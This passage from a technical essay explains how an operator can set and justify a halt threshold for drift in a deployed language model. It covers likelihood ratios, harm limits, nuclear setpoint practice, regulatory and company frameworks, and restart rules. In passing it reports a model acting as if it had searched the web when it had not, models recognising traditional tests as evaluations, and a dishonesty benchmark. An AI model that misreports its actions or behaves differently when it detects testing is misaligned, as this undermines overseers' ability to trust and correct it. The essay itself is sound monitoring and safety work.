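To get from test results to a probability, the operator also needs a prior, which is the probability of harmful drift before seeing the results. The odds of drift after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which a CUSUM chart also uses. A prior of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The required likelihood ratio is therefore

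(99 / 1) × C(false halt) / C(miss),

which is about 5 when a miss is 20 times as costly and 99 when the costs are equal.

Suppose the operator of the invented assistant judges each day's 500 questions separately, with a 1% prior each day. Reaching a likelihood ratio of 5 for a rise to 3% takes at least 17 failures, and reaching a ratio of 99 takes at least 24. A healthy model has 17 or more failures about once every 39 days, but 24 or more only about once in 28 years. A drifted model reaches 17 on about a third of days and 24 on about 2% of them. With the change in costs, a tripwire that fired every few weeks on a healthy model will probably never fire on one.

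The costs and the prior are guesses, since nobody knows exactly how much damage a bad medical answer does or how often updates do harm. The table shows the required likelihood ratio for nine combinations of guesses, with the number of failures in one day that would reach it in parentheses.

| Prior probability of drift | Miss costs the same as a false halt | Miss costs 20 times as much | Miss costs 100 times as much |
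|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 (29 failures) | 50 (22) | 10 (18) |
| 1% | 99 (24) | 5 (17) | 1 (13) |
| 10% | 9 (18) | 0.45 (11) | 0.09 (7) |

The halt level ranges from 7 failures to 29, although a healthy model averages 10 and a drifted one only 15. In the table's bottom right corner, the prior alone justifies a halt, so the operator should keep the model running only after a day with unusually few failures. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by one row and one column, and a single day's test can't settle their disagreement.

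The guesses matter less as evidence accumulates. After four weeks at 500 questions a day, the nine halt levels range from 340 to 363 failures. A healthy model averages 280 failures in that time and a drifted one 420, so nearly every result would lead to the same decision at all nine levels. But if the model has drifted, waiting four weeks exposes users to the higher failure rate, and an operator who has to act sooner depends more on the guesses.

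An operator can improve some of the guesses. The 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues watched averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year, or about 0.24% a day, and many of those changes were probably harmless. This suggests a prior well below 1% for an ordinary day and a higher one just after an announced update. The harm from a miss depends on when the next test is due. If the operator will test again tomorrow, waiting adds one day of extra failures, which is much less harmful than drift that nobody ever notices.

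A false alarm does less harm if the operator switches users to the previous version than if it takes the assistant offline, so the operator can justify switching on weaker evidence. If switching did a fifth as much harm, as it might, a miss would be 100 times as harmful as a false alarm instead of 20 times. With a 1% prior, that would lower the threshold from 17 failures to 13.

An operator who refuses to estimate how much worse a miss is than a false halt still implies an estimate by setting a threshold. The daily chart described earlier fires at 20 failures but not at 19. With a 1% prior, that makes sense only if a miss is between about four and six times as bad as a false halt. Writing the ratio down lets other people dispute it. OpenAI's framework gives no ratio, but the company says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out,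 which makes sense only if a miss would be the worse mistake.

### A harm limit set in advance

The cost formula allows any amount of harm if halting is expensive enough. A harm limit doesn't:

1. Before testing begins, the people responsible for the model can state the greatest amount of extra harm that its users should have to bear.
2. They can estimate how much harm a given rise in measured failures would cause.
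3. A model that would exceed the limit should stop, even if stopping is expensive.
4. Therefore, the tripwire should fire before failures rise far enough to exceed the limit.

As with a tolerance, developers have to set the limit before they see the results. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, makes this point about the European code, under which developers choose how much risk is acceptable but have to do so beforehand, so they can't relax the standard when a release is due.

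Someone still has to choose the harm limit. If an operator allows five extra dangerous answers a day, a critic can ask why it didn't choose two, and the operator can't settle that by calculation. Choosing a harm limit may therefore seem as arbitrary as choosing the threshold directly.

But each of the other arguments also depends on a chosen number: two years between needless halts, a particular sampling setting or a cost ratio of 20. The advantage of a harm limit is that the people affected can dispute it. A patient can say that five wrong doses a day is too many, but can't judge whether 12 standard deviations or a total variation distance of 0.5, the thresholds in Chauvin and colleagues' live trials, is too high. A doctor can say how serious the dosing errors would be. Nuclear engineers also start from harm when they derive a reactor's automatic shutdown settings from a safety limit.

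This reply answers the charge of arbitrariness but leaves open who should choose the threshold. An operator that loses money whenever its model is offline has an incentive to set the threshold too high. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much.

Koessler and colleagues are more worried about the second premise. They compare risk thresholds, which limit risk directly, with capability thresholds, which limit what a model may be able to do without further safeguards. They argue that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first define acceptable risk, use that definition to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

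The same approach suits drift. The operator can state the limit in terms of harm, convert it into a failure rate, and base the tripwire on that rate. The conversion is easier for the invented assistant than for the catastrophes that Koessler and colleagues have in mind. Doctors can read a sample of the assistant's failed answers and estimate how many would have hurt someone, but there are no cases to review for an attack that has never happened.

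A harm limit is the best of the four starting points for setting a tripwire. The other three arguments help put it into practice. Normal variation shows whether a test can enforce the limit at all, and a false-alarm budget determines how many questions the test needs. The cost formula is most useful when the operator has to act before the evidence is clear.

### Official rules and guidance

The EU, two US agencies and several AI developers have published documents on monitoring or stopping AI models. None of the documents from the EU, the FDA, NIST, OpenAI or xAI gives both a numerical threshold for halting a deployed model and reasons for choosing it.

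The EU's AI Act requires monitoring but doesn't set a threshold. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must write a monitoring plan and collect and analyze performance data for as long as a system is in use. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which may give providers more detail.

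The Code of Practice comes closer to requiring a tripwire. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. For each serious risk, a developer must define measurable tiers, explain how they keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or people get around its safeguards. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the developer must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

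A developer could meet that last requirement with a halt level, such as a failure rate of 3%, but the Code doesn't require a number. Developers must also define their tiers by capabilities, and may include a model's tendencies. A model that begins to give bad advice more often may have the same capabilities as before, so a developer that defined its tiers by capability alone could follow them and still miss most of the drift that users would notice.

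The FDA expects numerical criteria but leaves manufacturers to propose them. A manufacturer of an AI medical device can submit a plan for future updates, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without a new application. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan include acceptance criteria fixed in advance and that the manufacturer test each update against both the original device and the latest version. If an update fails the criteria and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

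One of the FDA's examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer wants to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies, so its plan limits how far sensitivity may fall below the original device's. The guidance gives that limit as a placeholder, "z%", with a footnote explaining that a real plan should give specific criteria whenever possible.

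The blank is reasonable because the acceptable loss of sensitivity depends on the device and the patients. The FDA also asks which clinical considerations the manufacturer used to develop its criteria, and whether there will be criteria for rolling back an update. A completed plan could therefore contain a numerical threshold for rollback, justified on medical grounds and reviewed by someone other than the manufacturer. But the current guidance, issued in August 2025, is nonbinding, and its firmest requirements concern whether to release an update, not when to withdraw one. According to FDA slides, the agency may also require a performance monitoring plan for devices that use generative AI.

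*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists the lack of established performance baselines and thresholds as a gap. NIST held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers for the report. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and one complained that it was unclear what anyone planned to do after detecting an anomaly. The report doesn't recommend a threshold or a method for choosing one.

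### Company policies

xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, is a rare example of a developer that published numbers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The framework gave no reasons for either number.

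Neither limit would have worked well as a tripwire for drift. A model's dishonesty rate could have risen from 5% to 45% without crossing the limit. The limit on restricted questions was much stricter, but the framework set no minimum number of questions for the test. With 100 questions, a model whose true answer rate is 7% would pass about one time in six.

Critics also doubted that the honesty limit measured the right thing. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post about an earlier version of the framework with the same limit, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model. If so, even a much lower limit would have given little protection against that risk. xAI has also used a modified version of MASK, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), and scores on that version can't be compared directly with a limit set for the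 original.

xAI has since dropped both numbers. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on June 30, refers instead to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It also says that xAI may temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably increase a risk, but it doesn't specify how large the increase must be. Dropping two poorly justified numbers may have been sensible, but outsiders can no longer check whether a particular model meets the company's standard.

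OpenAI's framework describes its tiers in words. For example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for cyberattacks if it substantially helps small groups by removing the bottlenecks that keep them from attacking on a larger scale. OpenAI says it decides in advance which test scores may indicate that a model has reached a new tier, but the framework doesn't list those scores, and the final decision reflects a "holistic judgment". The company also records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model might no longer hold.

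The severe harm that OpenAI wants to prevent includes, under the framework, a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. To derive a halt level from these figures, the company would also have to state how probable such an event may become before it stops the model.

Other companies may be more specific. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including xAI and OpenAI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers most often define acceptable risk through capability thresholds, whereas established risk management standards typically use explicit methods to determine how much risk is tolerable.

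These documents therefore offer little that an operator could copy as a halt level, so the operator still has to choose one. They offer better guidance on procedure, particularly the FDA's advice to fix the criteria before testing and the Code's requirement for a written justification with a safety margin.

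## Deriving a halt level from a harm limit

Many nuclear reactors shut down automatically when the pressure in their cooling system gets too high. Engineers derive the trip setting, the pressure that triggers the shutdown, from the damage they want to prevent. US law, reproduced in eCFR's *Technical specifications*, requires that the automatic action correct the problem before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. Safety limits protect the physical barriers that keep radioactive material from escaping.

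Engineers begin with an accident analysis, modeling how pressure would rise in a severe accident. ISA's *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000) explains that the model includes assumptions about how quickly the instruments respond. The analysis gives the analytical limit, the pressure at which the shutdown has to begin. This limit normally leaves out measurement error, so engineers subtract an allowance for it to get the highest acceptable setting.

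Dominion's *Allowable Values for North Anna Improved Technical Specifications* (2010) works through this for a plant in Virginia, in pounds per square inch:

2,391.3 (analytical limit) − 20.9 (measurement error) = 2,370.4.

Dominion set the trip at 2,360 for extra margin. Normal operating pressure was 2,235. The error allowance covered two groups of errors, one totaling 19.1 and the other 8.3. Independent errors rarely all go in the same direction, so Dominion combined the two totals by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 21 instead of 27. Errors known to go in one direction are added in full.

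The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) endorses a standard for these calculations, ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018). Under the standard, engineers must be 95% confident that the allowance for each random error covers at least 95% of cases. According to its preface, some plants had chosen a setting equal to the limit itself, which left no room for error. An operator who considers a 3% failure rate unacceptable and halts the model when the measured rate reaches 3% makes the same mistake.

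As with a reactor, the operator of a language model starts from the harm, allows for response time and measurement error, and only then chooses the setting. The calculation is harder for a language model, partly because drift is harder to distinguish from noise. North Anna's trip setting is 125 pounds per square inch above normal pressure, about six times the error allowance, while a drift from 2% to 3% raises the invented assistant's daily count by only 1.6 standard deviations. Reactor engineers also have a physical model that connects pressure to damage, and nobody has an equally good model connecting probe failures to injured users. Finally, a reactor's limit applies to the pressure at any moment, but a language model's failures add up, so the operator has to limit their total.

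### From 500 extra failures to a number of probes

Suppose the invented assistant has 20,000 relevant conversations a day, which fail at the same rate as the probes. The harm from a sudden drift is then

extra failures = 20,000 × rise in failure rate × (days to detect + days to act).

A rise from 2% to 3% adds 200 failures a day. The CUSUM chart described earlier takes about 4.5 days to detect the rise with 500 probes a day. If the operator needs another day to act, users get about 1,100 extra failures.

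Suppose doctors have read a sample of failed answers and the operator has set a harm limit of 500 extra failures per drift. That limit allows 2.5 days in total, of which 1.5 are for detection.

Lowering the threshold is a poor way to meet the harm limit. With 500 probes a day, the operator would have to halt the model whenever 13 or more fail in a day. This would detect the drift in 1.4 days on average and keep the extra failures to about 470, but it would also halt a healthy model about one day in five.

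Asking more questions works better. The table shows approximate averages for CUSUM charts that give a false halt about every ten months.

| Probes a day | Days to detect a rise to 3% | Extra failures, with one day to act |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.5 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 720 |
| 1,500 | 1.9 | 580 |
| 2,200 | 1.5 | 500 |

The operator therefore needs more than four times as many probes. If a rollback took minutes instead of a day, about 1,100 probes would be enough.

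These figures are averages, so even when the average is 500 extra failures, individual cases often exceed the limit. With 2,200 probes a day, the chart misses the drift on the first day in about 38% of cases, and each miss leads to at least 600 extra failures. A draft of the NRC's reactor guidance, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), makes a similar distinction between the fixed setting and the point at which the trip occurs, which varies randomly. The operator would need about 4,500 probes a day to stay within 500 extra failures in 95% of cases.

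Testing and acting faster takes fewer resources. If the operator spreads 2,200 probes over the day, updates the chart every hour and automates the rollback so that it takes an hour, a rise in the failure rate to 3% causes about 260 extra failures on average. The number of extra failures stays under 500 about nine times in ten.

### Small drifts can do more harm than large ones

The same calculation for other failure rates gives the following approximate totals.

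| New failure rate | Extra failures a day | Total with 500 probes a day and one day to act | Total with 2,200 probes spread over the day and one hour to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 40 | 2,400 | 1,400 |
| 2.5% | 100 | 1,500 | 480 |
| 3% | 200 | 1,100 | 260 |
| 4% | 400 | 1,200 | 210 |
| 6% | 800 | 1,700 | 200 |

With 500 probes a day, a rise to 2.2% does more total harm than a jump to 6%, because the jump is obvious on the first day while the small rise continues for about two months before the chart raises an alarm. On a chart designed to detect 3%, a typical day at 2.2% counts as evidence that the model is healthy, so the alarm comes only after a chance run of unusually high results.

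A larger daily test helps detect small drifts, which take a lot of data to find, but it doesn't solve the problem of the large drifts at the other end of the table, which need a fast response. If testing takes one day and acting takes another, a jump to 6% causes 1,600 extra failures however many probes the operator uses.

A monthly comparison with a fixed baseline limits the damage from small drifts. At 2,200 probes a day, the operator has 66,000 results after 30 days. If the approved version's 2% failure rate is well established, a healthy model should have about 1,320 failures, with a standard deviation of 36. A rule that rolls the model back at 1,404 failures would roll back a healthy model about once in eight years. If a model had failed 2.2% of questions all month, the rule would catch it about nine times in ten. Any lasting drift spans a full comparison period within 60 days of starting,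 so the rule usually limits the harm from a rise to 2.2% to about 2,400 extra failures. With the hourly chart alone, about one such drift in 20 would last more than 100 days and cause over 4,000 extra failures.

That cap is still nearly five times the harm limit. If the failure rate rose to 2.2%, the operator would have to detect the rise within 12.5 days to keep extra failures to 500, and that would take about 4,000 probes a day. Detecting a rise to 2.1% in time would take about 8,000 a day, because halving the drift doubles the time available but quadruples the total number of probes needed.

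No amount of testing can keep every small drift within the limit, so the operator also has to state the smallest lasting rise it will act on. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, the operator accepts up to 40 extra failures a day, or 14,600 a year, and should have to defend that number as it does the limit of 500.

### Do probe failures predict failures in use?

The weakest premise in the derivation is that real conversations fail at the same rate as probes. The best evidence on it comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers. They took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, had a new model write the next reply to each, and used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.

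The researchers compared these forecasts from regenerated conversations with results on OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously caused failures. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the regenerated conversations predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. For example, between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures involving violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in real use, while the failure rate on the challenging prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A tripwire based on those prompts could have halted GPT-5.1 even though these failures had become less common in real use.

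Even the regenerated conversations gave only rough estimates, with most forecasts within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. For GPT-5.4, assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same was about as accurate overall, although the new forecasts were usually better where rates had changed substantially. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test setup and the product, which engineers may be able to fix. The failures they studied were also much rarer than the assistant's 2%, so forecasts for the assistant could be more accurate.

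An operator can include this uncertainty in the derivation. Let r be the rise in the real failure rate divided by the rise in the failure rate on the probes. The calculations above assume r is 1. If r is 2, the 260 extra failures in the table become 520, which exceeds the limit. An operator who can't rule out a ratio of 2 should plan for a limit of 250, just as reactor engineers subtract an allowance for measurement error.

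The operator can estimate r by sampling real conversations, where privacy rules allow it. Scoring 3,000 of them with the same judge used for the probes is enough to measure a failure rate near 2% to within about half a percentage point. Doctors should also read some of these conversations, because real requests are messier than the probes and the judge may make different mistakes on them.

The operator needs to score samples from before and after several updates and compare how much the failure rates change on the probes and in real use. Two rates that are both 2% today can still move differently after an update. If an update raises failures by 1 percentage point on the probes and 1.8 points in real use, r is 1.8. At these rates, each comparison needs about 3,800 conversations per version. If both versions answer the same saved conversations, a change in what users ask won't be mistaken for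 a change in the model.

Saved conversations are also harder for a model to recognize as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for regenerated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. The main drawback is that a saved conversation tests only the next reply, and if the model uses tools, someone has to simulate the tools' results.

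The operator should keep measuring r after the first few updates. In the OpenAI data, failure rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than between consecutive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

### Failures too rare to count

Some failures, such as advising a user to take a fatal dose, are so harmful that even a few are unacceptable. The operator may run probes for months without seeing one, but that is weaker evidence of safety than it might seem.

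If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

*Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains this "rule of three", which works for samples larger than about 30. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who haven't yet had a disastrous complication.

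Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations therefore takes 300,000 probes without a failure, or 600 days at 500 probes a day. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, users would encounter about 120 failures in that time.

Looking for unknown kinds of failure takes even more data. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4, and could rule out only those more common than about 3 in 100,000. The rule of three would give a bound of about 0.4 in 100,000. Their bound is looser because they assumed their audit would notice a new behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviors.

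Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it produces a bad reply, even if most replies to it are fine. The highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably as the set gets larger, so they fit a line to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. Such forecasts can warn an operator that a danger is likely to appear at scale, but they are too imprecise to set a halt level.

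The operator also shouldn't treat the upper bound as an estimate. After 300 clean probes, the bound is 1%, which as an estimate would mean 200 fatal errors a day among 20,000 conversations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such cautious bounds in later decisions can backfire, and recommends combining the data with everything else known about the event. For the assistant, that includes how often similar models have made the same mistake.

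### When one event is enough

For the worst failures, one confirmed event should trigger the tripwire. Suppose the operator accepts at most one fatal dosing error in 10 million conversations. A model at that rate makes one about every 500 days, while a model that has drifted to 1 in 100,000 makes one every five days. An error on any given day is therefore about 100 times as likely if the model has drifted. Even if the operator had put the chance of such a drift at only 0.1%, one error would raise it to about 9%. Waiting for a second error would make the evidence much stronger, but that error could kill another person.

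This rule works only if healthy models almost never cause the event. If the operator accepted one failure per 100,000 conversations, a healthy model would trip the rule every five days. The operator would then have to count failures and look for a rise, as it does for ordinary failures. It should also reconsider whether a fatal error every five days is acceptable.

Judges make mistakes, so a person should promptly read each flagged conversation to confirm the event. A judge that wrongly flags 1 conversation in 1,000 would produce 20 false reports a day. The operator can suspend the affected feature during the review. Engineers can then replay the conversation many times on both the current and the approved version. If both give the fatal answer equally often, the approved version already had the problem, and going back to it won't remove the danger.

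### Choosing a response

Halting the model is only one possible response, and often not the best one.

| Response | What it prevents | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Nothing immediately | The alarm shows a change but no clear harm |
| Restrict | Failures in one feature or subject | The failures are concentrated, such as in questions about doses |
| Roll back | The extra failures since the last good version | An earlier version is available and known to be safer |
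| Halt | Every failure, along with every useful answer | The harm is severe and no safer version is available |

OpenAI used two of these during the GPT-4o episode, first changing the system prompt and then rolling the model back.

Halting the assistant also harms some users. At a 3% failure rate, the assistant fails in 600 of 20,000 conversations a day. A rollback prevents the 200 extra failures, while a halt prevents all 600 but turns everyone away. If being turned away did as much damage as a failed answer in more than 3% of conversations, a halt would do more harm than leaving the drifted model running. Someone who can't reach the assistant may call a pharmacist or may guess the dose. The operator should find out which is more common before it has to decide whether to halt, for example by asking users what they did during past outages.

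Nuclear law also allows responses other than a shutdown. A reactor that exceeds a safety limit must shut down, but if equipment falls below its required level of performance, the operator can sometimes take a pre-approved remedial action instead. Plants that reprocess nuclear fuel don't have to shut down after exceeding a safety limit if shutting down would make them less safe. An operator of a language model could likewise write down which alarms lead to a restriction, a rollback or a halt.

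### Fixing the restart condition in advance

A reactor that shuts down after exceeding a safety limit can't restart until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorizes it, and the plant's owner has to review the cause. Without a similar rule for language models, a company losing money while its model is halted will be tempted to accept the first encouraging test result.

That result may come without any repair. A tripwire tends to fire after an unusually bad run of results, so the next sample will probably look better even if the model is just as bad. The operator should therefore restart the model only if it passes fresh probes, with the pass mark chosen beforehand.

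For the assistant, the operator could require at most 40 failures in 1,750 fresh probes. A model that has returned to a 2% failure rate would pass about five times in six. A model still failing 3% of probes would pass about 4% of the time, but its chance of passing at least once would rise to about 20% if engineers could run the test five times. The rule should therefore limit the number of attempts and require engineers to find and fix a problem before each new one.

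After a fatal error, the operator can't realistically require a clean test before restarting the assistant, because showing that the error occurs less than once in 10 million conversations would take 30 million trials. The operator could instead require engineers to find the cause and the repaired model to pass thousands of replays of the original conversation and variations on it. Those replays can show that the known failure has become rare, but they provide little evidence about other dangerous conversations. The assistant should therefore return without dosing advice at first, and someone whose pay doesn't depend on the assistant's revenue should decide when to restore that advice.
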